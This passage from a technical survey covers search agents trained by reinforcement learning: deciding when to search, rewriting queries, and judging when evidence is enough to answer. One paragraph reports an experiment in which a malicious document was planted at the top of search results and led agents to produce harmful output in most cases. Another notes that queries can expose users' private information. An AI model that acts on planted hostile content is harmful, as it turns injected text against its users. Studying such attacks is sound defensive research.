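β-GRPO uses the model's confidence instead of a count. It looks at the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its search queries, and favours correct attempts in which this confidence is above a threshold. The idea is that an unsure model often searches badly. But a model can also be very confident about how to word a query for a fact it already knows. In Chen and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, β-GRPO raised multi-hop EM from 45.4 to 46.4 but reduced the number of searches only from 3.16 to 3.01.

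HiPRAG judges each step of an attempt separately and penalises unnecessary searches. This is more precise than one penalty for the whole attempt, but it needs another model to judge the steps. In Tang and colleagues' tests, HiPRAG made 2.19 searches, compared with 2.94 for an agent trained with an outcome reward alone, but it still searched on every question that the model could answer from memory.

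### When the search results may be wrong too

The methods above mostly test whether the model knows the answer. KbPO, the method in *Trust Within?* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), also tests whether the search returned anything useful. Before training, it samples several answers from the model's memory and counts the model as knowing the answer if at least 60% are correct. During training, another language model scores the retrieved passages, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as good evidence. These two results determine what the agent should do.

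| | Good evidence | Poor evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Combine memory and evidence | Rely on memory |
| Model does not know | Rely on the evidence | Refuse to answer |

A judge model classifies what the agent did, and the agent gains a fixed bonus if the classification matches the table and loses the same amount if it does not. Feng and colleagues also measure how similar the sampled answers are to each other, and use this to choose training questions whose answers the model either clearly knows or clearly does not.

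In Feng and colleagues' own comparison, removing the bonus lowered the three-billion-parameter agent's average F1 on five datasets from 28.1 to 20.8. Comparisons with other agents are harder to interpret because the main measure, failure rate, counts every refusal as a success, so an agent that refused every question would have a failure rate of 0%. With a seven-billion-parameter model, KbPO's failure rate was 58.0%, compared with 69.3% for Search-R1.

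A bonus signals whether the agent chose correctly, but not how to reason towards that choice. *KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) adds guidance on every token. It runs two copies of the same model. The "teacher" copy receives hints about how reliable its memory and the evidence are and what it should do, while the "student" receives only the normal input. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's, so that the student learns to behave as if it had the hints.

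The comparison between the two copies depends on the desired behaviour. When the model should refuse, the student learns to cover the range of answers the teacher gives, since there are many good ways to explain that the evidence is insufficient. When the model should combine memory with evidence, the student learns to avoid anything the teacher would be unlikely to write. The other two cases mix these objectives. KbSD had a failure rate of 41.2%, compared with 58.0% for KbPO, again counting refusals as successes.

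Better guidance did not eliminate unnecessary searches. In one test, the KbSD agent had to name the organisation that the submarine HMAS AE1 belonged to. It searched ten times before answering the Royal Australian Navy, which was already in the question as the organisation that HMAS Platypus belonged to. The agent's reward includes no penalty for searching and gives some credit for valid tool use, so it had little incentive to stop sooner.

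### Is it worth searching less?

Tang and colleagues compared several 7-billion-parameter agents on the seven datasets and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The last column shows how often each agent searched when the model could have answered from memory.

| Agent | Accuracy (%) | Searches per question | Unnecessary searching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 50.2 | 2.94 | 100.0 |
| HiPRAG | 49.8 | 2.19 | 100.0 |
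| SAAS | 48.7 | 0.97 | 45.9 |
| Search-R1 | 42.9 | 1.25 | 82.8 |

SAAS used less than half as many searches as HiPRAG and was about one point less accurate. The fairest comparison is with the agent in the first row, which Tang and colleagues trained with an F1 reward and no search penalty. SAAS made 67% fewer searches than that agent and scored 1.5 points lower. The two agents were within 0.6 points on single-fact questions, but SAAS was 2.7 to 4.0 points behind on HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. SAAS averaged only 0.96 searches on HotpotQA, whose questions need at least two linked facts, so it probably still searched too little on some of them.

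Papers report different search counts for Search-R1. Tang and colleagues report 1.25 searches per question for the seven-billion-parameter version, and Lin and colleagues found 1.64 with a three-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues report 1.05 on single-fact questions and 3.77 on multi-hop questions, an average of about 2.6 over the seven datasets. The versions tested differ in their checkpoints, prompts and training data. A method can seem to search more or less often depending on which version it is compared with, so comparisons of search counts are only reliable within the same set of experiments.

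The main objection to these methods is that always searching is often slightly more accurate. Search-R1 beat AdaSearch by 2.1 points with Qwen and by 1.7 with Llama. Tang and colleagues' agent without a penalty beat SAAS by 0.7 to 1.5 points with all three models they tried. But searches usually cost money. The agent without a penalty made 1.97 more searches per question than SAAS to get 1.5 more correct answers per hundred questions. At $5 per thousand queries, the price that Lin and colleagues quote for Google's search service, each additional correct answer would cost about 66 cents, which may be worth paying for a medical question but not for a trivia game. Skipping searches also saves time. AdaSearch was 20% faster than Search-R1 on average, even though it made a separate decision before each attempt.

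The objection is also weaker because misleading passages can lead an agent to replace a correct answer from memory with a wrong one. AKBE made fewer searches than Chen and colleagues' ordinary agent and was also more accurate, so reducing searches does not always conflict with improving accuracy.

Searching can expose an agent to deliberately harmful documents. Lin and colleagues placed a malicious document at the top of the first search results, which led to harmful output in 91.7% of cases with Search-R1 and 76.7% with AdaSearch. The whole difference comes from AdaSearch searching less often, on 80% of these questions compared with 97% for Search-R1. When AdaSearch did search, it was no better at resisting the attack.

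Queries can also reveal private information to whoever runs the search engine. An agent that answers a question about a user's illness from memory does not send the details to anyone else. Lin and colleagues mention this risk but do not measure it.

On the live web, an agent may need to search even for a fact it recalls accurately, because the fact may have changed since its training. Experiments on a frozen copy of Wikipedia can't show this risk of answering from memory.

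## How does an agent learn to write and rewrite queries?

An agent that decides to search must write a query, and it may have to rewrite it several times. The best wording depends on the retriever and the corpus, so people often cannot tell in advance which query will work. But a program can easily measure what a query returned, and researchers used reinforcement learning to rewrite queries years before they trained language models as search agents.

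### Six ways to change a query

The agent in the running example began with the query "Ruth Scurr husband university". The table shows six ways it could have continued, of which only "John Dunn education" comes from the real attempt.

| Operation | Possible next query | When it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose the question | "Ruth Scurr husband" | The query asks for two facts at once |
| Add a term from a passage | "John Dunn education" | An earlier result supplied a name |
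| Narrow | "John Dunn political theorist education" | The results are about another John Dunn |
| Broaden | "John Dunn political theorist" | The right page does not use the word "education" |
| Switch direction | "political theorists who studied at Cambridge" | The direct route has failed |
| Repeat | The same query again | The search engine can return something new |

One query can combine several operations. "John Dunn education" uses a name from the first search and also decomposes the question, because it covers only where Dunn studied. The survey by Lin and colleagues describes ParallelSearch, a method that rewards a model for splitting questions with independent parts into parallel queries and penalises it for searching too much.

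Small changes in a query's wording can decide whether the agent finds the answer. Wen and colleagues give the example of an agent looking for the birth date of Kevin McCarthy, an actor born in 1914. The query "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy" returned the American politician, born in 1965, and the agent found no answer. Adding "actor" to the query returned the right man.

*ReFormeR* (Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues, 2026) divides up the operations differently. A language model compared 10,000 queries with better-performing rewrites and summarised the differences as ten patterns, including "contextual restriction" (narrowing), "generalization" (broadening) and "temporal adjustment". None of the patterns involves using a name from an earlier result, since each pair contained only a query and its rewrite. ReFormeR selects a pattern and then rewrites the query to fit it, without reinforcement learning.

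### Query rewriting before search agents

Nogueira and Cho (2017), in *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small neural network to build a better query from available words. The program ran the original query, pooled its words with those of the documents it returned, and had the network give each word a probability of inclusion. It then sampled a new query and ran it. The reward *R* was recall, the share of the relevant documents that appeared in the top 40 results. For each query, training minimised

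(*R* − *R̄*) Σ −log P(*t* | *q*₀),

where *q*₀ is the original query, the sum covers the chosen words *t*, and *R̄* is a second network's prediction of the reward. This is REINFORCE with a baseline. The network soon stopped trying new words, so Nogueira and Cho added a term to the objective that favours less certain choices.

They tested the method on three tasks: finding the paragraphs of a Wikipedia section from its title, finding the Wikipedia article that answers a *Jeopardy!* clue, and finding the papers a given paper cites. The table gives recall in per cent.

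| Method | Wikipedia sections | *Jeopardy!* | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original query | 43.6 | 23.4 | 12.9 |
| Fixed rule for adding words from the results | 45.1 | 30.5 | 12.3 |
| Supervised choice of words | 45.3 | 31.1 | 14.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 47.9 | 33.7 | 15.1 |
| Estimated upper bound for reinforcement learning | 55.9 | 42.4 | 24.6 |

Reinforcement learning did best on all three tasks, although on *Jeopardy!* the fixed rule gained about seven points compared with its ten. The supervised method learned from labels showing whether each word helped when added on its own. Reinforcement learning scores the whole query, so it can also learn which words work well together.

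Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017), in *Ask the Right Questions*, based the reward on the answer instead of the retrieved documents. Their agent sent 20 rewrites of a *Jeopardy!* clue to BiDAF, a question-answering model that it could not inspect or change, and another network picked the best of the returned answers. The reward for each rewrite was the F1 score of BiDAF's answer to it. Before reinforcement learning, they taught the rewriter to write English by training it to translate between the six official UN languages and then to paraphrase English questions.

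The complete system scored 11.4 F1 points higher than BiDAF with the original clues, a gain that includes the benefit of choosing among 20 answers. The agent learned techniques from keyword search, such as reducing words to their stems and giving more weight to informative terms, and its successful rewrites did not read like natural paraphrases. Because BiDAF received the same Google snippets whatever the rewrite, the agent was learning to phrase questions for BiDAF rather than to find new documents.

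Buck and colleagues' agent also produced all its rewrites without seeing any results. Nogueira and Cho's network used the results of one search to write the next query. Neither system had to carry out a chain of searches in which each result determines the next query.

### Scoring each query

Later search agents can carry out such chains. But as described earlier, training with an outcome reward can leave them writing queries that find less evidence than the untrained model's. Jin and colleagues' bonus for retrieving the reference answer did not help much. Wen and colleagues' method, SmartSearch, evaluates queries more carefully and has the agent retry the weak ones.

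A query scores 1 if it is both novel and useful, and 0 otherwise. It is novel if no more than a set number of the retrieved documents appeared in earlier searches. It is useful if the agent needed the information and the results contain it. A three-billion-parameter language model judges usefulness with access to the reference answer, so this method works only during training.

The judge can be strict, because its instructions require results that answer the query completely. A search for "Ruth Scurr husband" should pass, because the results name John Dunn. In its actual first query, the agent also asked for his university, which was missing from the results. The judge might therefore give that query 0, even though it returned the name the agent needed next.

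If a query scores 0, the same small model rewrites it, using an explanation of what went wrong, and the agent continues from there. For example, if the agent searches for "John Dunn" and reads about the wrong man, the model might change the query to "John Dunn political theorist education". The old and new attempts are identical up to that query, so comparing them shows much more clearly whether the wording mattered than comparing two unrelated attempts would.

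Training has three stages. The model first imitates correct attempts in which every query scored 1. It then learns from pairs of attempts to prefer correct answers and, when both answers are equally good, better queries. The last stage uses GRPO on hard questions, with the reward

*r* = max(1 − γ*n*_weak, φ_min) for a correct answer,

*r* = min(γ*n*_good, φ_max) for a wrong answer,

plus a bonus for the correct format. Here *n*_weak and *n*_good count the queries that scored 0 and 1, γ is the value of one query (not a discount factor here), and the two φ terms limit how much queries can matter. With γ = 0.1, for example, a correct answer after one weak query would earn 0.9, and a wrong answer after two good queries would earn 0.2, provided the limits allow it. Good queries add nothing to a correct answer, so an agent that can already answer correctly gains nothing by adding more of them.

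Wen and colleagues tested the parts of the method by removing them at each stage. The table gives the average EM of a three-billion-parameter model on four multi-hop datasets.

| Training stage | Complete method | No query scores | No rewriting of weak queries | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 31.7 | 28.7 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Learning from pairs | 33.5 | 32.2 | 31.4 | not run |
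| GRPO | 37.5 | 35.1 | 35.8 | 34.8 |

In the last stage, scoring the queries adds 1.0 point to plain GRPO and rewriting them adds 0.3, but doing both adds 2.7. This makes sense because rewriting produces attempts with different queries, and the scores show which attempts had better ones.

The 2.7-point gain measures the effect of these techniques in the GRPO stage better than the 13-point lead over Search-R1 that Wen and colleagues also report, because Search-R1 had no imitation stage. Even the version that imitated correct attempts without checking their queries scored 28.7, compared with 24.5 for Search-R1.

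The judge is also imperfect, as its judgments matched people's on a little over 80% of the queries in 100 attempts. Replacing it with a model about ten times larger raised the final F1 by less than one point but made scoring and rewriting take nearly five times as long.

The reward is still a single number for the whole attempt, whereas other methods reward each search for the new information it brings.

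### Learning from the rank of the right passage

Coelho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multi-Step Query Rewriting via Corpus Feedback for Conversational Search*, studied rewriting without the added task of answering. A user in a conversation asks something like "When was it released?", and the agent has to find a passage that answers it. The agent can take four actions:

- write a self-contained version of the question
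- rephrase it in other words
- write a short imaginary passage that answers the question, and use that as the query
- stop

The imaginary passage can help because it may share more words with a real answer than the question does. The agent can search up to five times, and it sees the top five passages from each search before choosing its next action. Unlike the retrieval programs described earlier, these actions change only the text of the query.

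The reward depends on the rank *k* of the right passage in the results of the last query. For the top ten ranks it is 2 − (*k* − 1)/9, which gives 2 for first place and 1 for tenth. It falls from 1 to 0 between ranks 11 and 100 and is 0 for any rank after that. Moving the passage from rank 80 to rank 30 therefore increases the reward, although a user reading the first page would see no difference. Earlier queries receive no reward of their own and affect the final reward only if their results help the agent write a better final query.

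The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on a larger model's attempts to teach it the format, then trained it with GRPO. The table gives nDCG@3, here out of 100, on TopiOCQA, a set of conversations that often change topic. The score is higher the closer the right passage is to the top of the results, and 0 if it is outside the top three.

| What the agent may do | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
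|---|---|---|
| One free rewrite | 18.8 | 32.5 |
| One rewrite of a chosen type | 14.5 | 22.5 |
| Up to five rewrites of chosen types | 17.5 | 40.6 |

Fine-tuning alone gave the five-step agent no advantage. It benefited from repeated searching only when trained with a reward that depended on the retriever. On QReCC, an easier dataset, it beat the single free rewrite by only 1.4 points. Coelho and colleagues did not test an agent that could make five free rewrites, so the experiment does not show whether the set of types helps or the extra searches account for the whole gain.

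Reinforcement learning also gave the agent a routine that neither the prompt nor the reward specified. Before training, 60% of attempts began with a self-contained question. Afterwards all of them did, and most ended with an imaginary passage. The agent based these passages on its search results. When the researchers replaced those results with ones for an unrelated query, the score fell from 40.6 to 25.3. However, the agent rarely copied the text, and at least half of the passages contained no run of eight words from the search results.

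A fixed rule for adding words from the first results scored only 15.6, so learning what to take from a passage made a large difference here. But the five-step agent mostly ranked the right passage higher and seldom found one that a single rewrite missed. It placed the right passage in the top ten for 59.6% of questions, compared with 58.9% for one free rewrite. The agent also had no incentive to use fewer searches, and on TopiOCQA it used all five in 93% of attempts.

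### What agents do in practice

Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues (2026), in *A Picture of Agentic Search*, recorded the queries of three agents trained by reinforcement learning: two sizes of Search-R1, and AutoRefine, which also summarises what it finds. They compared each query with the earlier ones in the same attempt to see whether it added words to the previous query, removed words from it, repeated it exactly, returned to an older query or changed in some other way.

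The larger Search-R1 agent tended to alternate between changing its query substantially and returning to an older one. It added or removed words mainly in the first few searches, and from the third search on it sometimes sent the same query twice in a row. It returned to old queries less often on HotpotQA, which it had trained on, than on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Pezzuti and colleagues suggest that it falls back on old queries when its learned strategies fail.

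Most attempts were too short for the agent to return to an older query, which takes at least three searches. The larger agent averaged 1.7 searches on HotpotQA with BM25. But a few attempts became very long loops, and one by the smaller agent reached 186 searches.

The categories are also crude because they reflect how much the wording changed, not whether the agent had a good reason to change it. "John Dunn education" shares no words with "Ruth Scurr husband university", so it counts as a substantial change, just as a query on an irrelevant subject would.

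*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines where the words in a query come from, using 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In the first round of searching, about 80% of the query terms appeared in the conversation so far and about 30% in the user's latest message (a term can appear in both). In later rounds, more of the new terms came from search results. A small but growing share appeared in none of these sources and probably came from the model's memory. This tracing is approximate, because the model might have used a word even if it hadn't appeared in the search results.

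Queries also became more specific with each round, naming more exact dates, places, people and organisations. Claude sent one query at a time, while the other three often sent several at once. The harness also affects this, because when Amani and colleagues used models from the same companies through programming interfaces, only OpenAI's still sent queries in parallel. They did not examine how the companies had trained the assistants, so their results cannot show how much of the assistants' search behaviour comes from reinforcement learning.

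### Does the agent or the retriever cause repetition?

Rewritten queries often return documents the agent has already seen. In *ITER*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 26,482 attempts by Tongyi-DeepResearch, an Alibaba agent whose training included reinforcement learning after other stages. Each search returned ten documents. All ten were new in the first search, but an average of only 7.6 were new in the second, 6.6 in the third and 3.9 from the eighth on. More than half of the documents the agent had opened came back in a later search, and 44% of these reappearances were at the top of the results.

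The agent varied its queries. On a scale where identical meanings score 1, consecutive queries had an average similarity of 0.66, compared with 0.24 for queries from different attempts. Some similarity is unavoidable when an agent keeps working on one question. But the retriever received only the latest query and had no information about which documents the agent had already read.

Repeating an exact query is more clearly a fault of the policy, because Pezzuti and colleagues' agents searched a fixed collection, where the same query returned the same three passages. Adding a second model to reorder BM25's results hardly changed the agents' behaviour, and Pezzuti and colleagues conclude that learned behaviour matters more than retrieval quality. However, neither version of their search engine used earlier queries, so the comparison does not test whether a retriever that uses them would help.

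Chen and colleagues built such a retriever, also called ITER, and left the agent unchanged. The retriever receives the current query, the original question, the agent's latest reasoning and the earlier queries. They used supervised learning to train it on the agent's past behaviour. A document that the agent opened after a search and found useful should rank high for that search. Useful documents that the agent had already read should rank lower, because they add nothing new.

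The table shows the percentage of questions that Tongyi-DeepResearch answered correctly with different retrievers. InfoSeek-Eval has 300 multi-hop questions similar to those in the training data, and BrowseComp-Plus has 830 harder questions from outside that data. LRAT is an earlier retriever that also learned from agents' behaviour.

| Retriever and what it receives | InfoSeek-Eval | BrowseComp-Plus |
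|---|---|---|
| BM25: current query | 77.3 | 31.1 |
| LRAT: current query | 72.0 | 43.7 |
| ITER: current query | 72.0 | 45.3 |
| ITER: current query and reasoning | 76.3 | 48.1 |
| ITER: current query, question and earlier queries | 79.3 | 45.7 |
| ITER: all four | 78.7 | 49.2 |
| ITER: all four, without training to rank already-read documents lower | 79.0 | 43.5 |

The complete version beat LRAT by 6.7 and 5.5 points, and it also beat LRAT with each of the five other agents Chen and colleagues tried. On InfoSeek-Eval, though, it scored only 1.4 points higher than BM25, which needs no training.

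In another test, a retriever given the current query and the original question scored 78.0 and 44.2, and adding the earlier queries raised those scores by only 1.3 and 1.5 points. Much of the rest of the gain comes from including what the agent is trying to find out in the retriever's input. Without training to rank already-read documents lower, the score drops by 5.7 points on BrowseComp-Plus, but this training does not matter much on InfoSeek-Eval.

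These results show that a better-informed retriever can help an agent whose policy stays the same. Chen and colleagues did not measure how many of ITER's search results were new, so we can't tell whether it reduces repetition. The agent also used its tools about as often with ITER (39.5 times per question on BrowseComp-Plus) as with LRAT (40.0).

Removing every repeated document would be a mistake, because agents sometimes overlook a useful document the first time it appears. While collecting training data, Chen and colleagues filled each result list with unseen documents and showed the titles of repeated ones separately. In 27% of the cases where the agent opened a useful document, an earlier search had already returned it. Overlooking documents is also a problem for SmartSearch's novelty test, which can score a well-worded query 0 because the retriever returned old documents, even if the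 agent had missed the one it needed.

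## How does an agent judge that it has enough evidence to answer?

After each search, an agent must decide whether to answer or search again. It can stop too late (a form of over-search) or too early (under-search). The stopping rule described earlier depends on the agent's chance of answering correctly, which the agent can't observe.

Researchers define "enough evidence" in two ways. Under one definition, an agent has enough when it would answer correctly if it stopped now, even by guessing. Under the stricter definition, the retrieved passages must support the answer. Error rates measured under different definitions are not directly comparable.

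### Trained agents make both mistakes

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) used the first test in *To Search or Not to Search*, replaying finished attempts and changing one decision at a time. Wherever the agent had searched, they made it answer with the information it already had, and counted the search as over-search if that answer was correct. They counted every wrong final answer as under-search. The table gives both rates, in per cent, for Qwen2.5 models before and after Search-R1's training.

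| Model | Dataset | Over-search before | Over-search after | Under-search before | Under-search after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Natural Questions | 12.7 | 32.8 | 76.5 | 52.1 |
| 7B | HotpotQA | 17.1 | 30.2 | 71.7 | 54.3 |
| 7B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.2 | 39.2 | 57.9 | 40.9 |
| 14B | Natural Questions | 19.3 | 32.3 | 65.9 | 50.2 |
| 14B | HotpotQA | 22.0 | 29.3 | 62.1 | 52.2 |
| 14B | 2WikiMultiHopQA | 23.6 | 32.0 | 54.4 | 36.3 |

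Reinforcement learning made under-search less common and over-search more common in all six comparisons. On every dataset, the 14B model searched less after training, so more searching cannot fully explain these changes. A trained model can probably answer correctly at more points in the search process, so a larger share of the searches it still makes are unnecessary.

The under-search rates overstate how often agents stop searching too early, because an agent can also answer wrongly when it misreads a passage or the corpus lacks the fact. Another search would not help in either case.

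Which error is more common depends on the type of question. On HotpotQA's comparison questions, where the agent can look up two things separately, the over-search rate was 73.8% and the under-search rate was 19.3%. On bridge questions, where one fact leads to the next as in the Scurr example, the rates were 31.9% and 48.1%. Agents also adjusted too little when questions required more facts. The average number of searches rose only from 2.5 on questions that needed two supporting facts to 2.8 on those that needed five or more, while the under-search rate rose from 39.9% to 70.0%.

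*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents SeekBench, a benchmark in which a search result counts as good evidence if it is both clear and sufficient. GPT-4.1-mini labelled search results on both criteria in 28,493 attempts by six agents: an untrained Qwen2.5-7B model, the same model with examples in its prompt, and four agents trained by reinforcement learning. The trained agents answered before finding good evidence in 76.5% of their attempts.

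That figure is hard to reconcile with the same study's finding that 35.3% of the trained agents' attempts ended in an answer without ever reaching good evidence, compared with 63.1% for the untrained model. An answer ends the attempt, so the two measures should nearly agree unless they have different denominators. This makes the improvement over the untrained model easier to trust than either measure's absolute value. Good evidence clearly mattered, since the trained agents were right in 31.6% of the answers they gave with it and 8.4% of those they gave without any supporting evidence.

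SeekBench is also lenient on multi-hop questions, because GPT-4.1-mini compared each result with the query that produced it. A search for "Ruth Scurr husband" that returned John Dunn's name would count as good evidence, although the result does not show where he studied.

Search-R1 was the most cautious of the four trained agents. It had the lowest share of attempts in which it answered without ever reaching good evidence (22.6%) and the highest share in which it reached good evidence but gave no answer (18.7%). An attempt by ReSearch illustrates late stopping. Asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5, the agent retrieved a passage naming Jack Dee as the winner, wrote that it still had to find the winner, and searched again before giving the right answer.

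### What the decision to stop may depend on

An agent can appear to know when to stop while following a superficial rule. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-billion-parameter model to decide when a simulated doctor had asked a patient enough questions to make a diagnosis. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples, the model was more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, regardless of what the patient had said. On skin conditions, which were not in its training data, it did worse than stopping after a fixed number of questions.

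Liu and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of conversations that differed only in the last question and answer. In one version, the last answer sharply raised the chance of a correct diagnosis, and the label was "terminate". In the other, a different last question left the chance below 30%, and the label was "continue". The model could not tell the two versions apart by length, so it had to use the content. In three example conversations, its probability of stopping now jumped at the answers that settled the diagnosis. The study used medical conversations, not searches, but a search agent could also learn to rely on length, because later turns usually come with more evidence.

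An agent's own assessment of its knowledge is also an unreliable guide to whether it needs to search. When Zhang, Dong and colleagues asked an agent whether it already knew the answer, it said yes before 57.5% of its unnecessary searches and 48.6% of its useful ones.

### How much would perfect stopping gain?

In *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*, Weimeng Luo measured how much Search-R1 loses by stopping at the wrong time. The seven-billion-parameter agent answered 200 HotpotQA questions with at most four searches each. At every stage of an attempt, Luo gave the question and the passages found so far to a separate answering step, called a probe. The agent never saw the probe's output.

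Of the agent's 523 searches, 143 (27.3%) came when the probe could already give the correct answer. These searches came from 70 questions. The agent still answered 60 of those questions correctly, so the extra searches only added time, but it answered the other ten incorrectly. Stopping each attempt at the first correct answer would therefore have raised EM from 46.5% to 51.5%. Alternatively, perfect stopping could have removed 131 searches, a quarter of the total, without losing any of the agent's correct answers.

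Both results are upper limits, because finding the right stopping points required the answer key. Stopping earlier would not have helped with the 48.5% of questions for which neither the agent nor the probe gave a correct answer at any stage. For those, the agent would have needed better queries, better reading or more searches.

The 27.3% also combines two kinds of decision. Up to 37 of the 143 searches were first searches on questions the model could answer from memory, and the rest came after the agent had already retrieved something.

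Luo next trained a two-billion-parameter model as a judge, using 3,009 states from 900 other HotpotQA questions. Given the question and the evidence, the judge classifies the evidence as sufficient or insufficient and lists what is missing. The search ends as soon as the judge's score for "sufficient" passes a fixed threshold.

On 800 new questions, the judge reduced the number of searches by 3.7%, from 2,081 to 2,004. EM fell from 44.9% to 44.3%, as six answers changed from right to wrong and one from wrong to right. The judge stopped 69 attempts early, but 27 of these stops were unsafe, meaning that they failed Luo's test for whether a correct answer was already available. It stopped safely on only 42 of the 294 questions where a safe stop was possible (14%). The 3.7% reduction does not account for the computation needed to run the judge.

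### Why a good ranking can give a bad stopping rule

A common way to evaluate such a judge is average precision, which is high if the judge gives higher scores to states where the agent can safely stop than to states where it can't. A judge can improve on this measure and still make worse stopping decisions. In a preliminary experiment, Luo trained a judge on plain yes-or-no labels. Its average precision rose from 0.732 to 0.828, but when the judge decided when to stop, EM fell from 36.5% to 31.5% and the average number of searches fell from 2.64 to 1.43.

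This is possible because average precision is calculated over all states, whereas a stopping rule ends each attempt at the first state that passes the threshold. One early mistake therefore ends the attempt, however well the judge would have scored the later states. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10% of insufficient states and its errors are independent. If a question needs three searches, the agent passes through three insufficient states, so the chance of a premature stop is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. For a question that needs six searches, it is 47%.

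A second problem is that average precision doesn't show whether a threshold is well placed, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Scores of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same ranking as scores of 0.3 and 0.2, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts the first two and rejects the others. Luo chose the final judge's threshold so that at least 90% of its stopping decisions on a validation set would be right. The judge made only 11 stopping decisions there, and ten were right. On the test questions, 62% of its stopping decisions were right.

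In the preliminary experiment, training the judge to list missing information reduced wrong decisions to stop from 99 to 24. EM recovered to 35.5%, but the average number of searches rose to 2.39, so most of the reduction in searches was lost.

### When the search tool stops working

An agent may also search for too long because it has found nothing useful. According to *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), incorrect attempts were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and 48% to 64% of the incorrect attempts never retrieved a document with the needed evidence. The paper calls the long tail of these attempts rational because the agent still lacks an answer, but continuing makes sense only while another search has a reasonable chance of success.

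Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents give up on a search tool that has failed. Six of their seven agents were general-purpose models following a prompt, and only Search-R1 had learned to search through reinforcement learning. Each HotpotQA question came with its own collection of ten paragraphs, and the general-purpose models had eight actions, including the final answer. The harness simulated a failure by replacing a search result with a paragraph from another question.

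The tool worked throughout, failed throughout, failed for the first one, two or three results, or failed from the third result on. With this mix, an agent does poorly if it always gives up at the first bad result or never gives up.

After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy whether the result was useful. The models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents went on to answer at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and almost always kept searching until its budget ran out. When the harness made it answer at this point instead, it was right on 114 of the 284.

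Llama-3.1-8B also estimated its chances of success if it continued searching and if it answered at once. Its estimates favoured answering at 595 decision points, but it answered at only 32 of them, so overestimating the benefit of another search does not fully explain why it kept searching.

### Separating evidence from elapsed time

An agent that answers after many useless results may be responding to the results or simply to the number of steps. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore compare attempts at the same step:

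Δ = P(answer | every result so far was useless) − P(answer | the latest result was useless, but an earlier one was useful).

If an agent at its fifth step answers in 40% of the first kind of case and 10% of the second, Δ is +0.30. Δ is positive for an agent that counts useless results and zero for one that answers at a set time. A negative Δ means the agent is more likely to answer when it has found something useful earlier. This can be sensible, but it also means that a run of failures does not make the agent give up. Δ combines decisions after three to six results and excludes the last action before the deadline.

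The table shows Δ for the four open general-purpose models, with different prompts and with a rule in the harness.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission, stated budget and countdown | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| Permission and a written stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
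| Stated budget and a price per search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Stopping rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |
| Stated budget and enforced rule | +0.21 | +0.27 | +0.20 | +0.19 |

Qwen3-8B stopped too soon when it was allowed to answer from memory. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result. Allowing answers from memory hardly changed how the other two small models behaved.

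Stating the budget made the three smaller models answer, but mostly on their final action, which accounted for 51% to 79% of their answers when the tool was failing. Doubling the budget from eight actions to 16 moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth, and the extra searches brought no gain.

The written rule was to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it, and the other models didn't. When a model lost 0.05 points per search and earned 1 point for a correct answer, the smaller models still answered at the deadline. Showing a model its own judgments and a running count didn't make it stop when the count reached five either.

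More reasoning led to earlier answers but did not improve their timing. When the tool was failing, Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 97% of questions with reasoning mode on and 11% with it off. It also answered before getting any real result on 47% of the questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

The last remedy forced the model to answer after five useless results in a row by having the harness remove every other action. This makes Δ positive by design, so success rates are the better test. Averaged over the six failure patterns, success rates rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5. A control rule that received "useless" signals equally often but at random times did 1.1 to 2.9 points worse on the smaller models, so part of the gain came from basing the signals on the evidence. Doubling the budget did not change the stopping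 point.

The enforced rule was sometimes less accurate than another option. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on 23.7% of questions with the rule and 32.8% with only a stated budget, because its main fault was answering too early. The limit of five also suited tools that recover within three failures. When the tool recovered after exactly five, the rule made the agent give up just too soon, which lowered success by 21 points for Qwen3-8B and 14 points for Qwen3-32B.

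Search-R1 used its own training prompt, so its results should be considered separately from the other models'. With a failing tool, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole search budget on 45%. It also labelled 89% of real results useless, so its judgments are an unreliable measure. Zhang, Wan and colleagues therefore compared attempts by when the tool had actually failed. Calculated this way, the contrast was −0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. After judging five results useless, the agent answered on 29 of 165 questions, more often than most of the untrained models. The enforced rule raised its average success by 2.4 points. These results come from one trained agent, but they suggest that an outcome reward alone does not teach an agent to abandon a failed tool.

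### Checking each required claim

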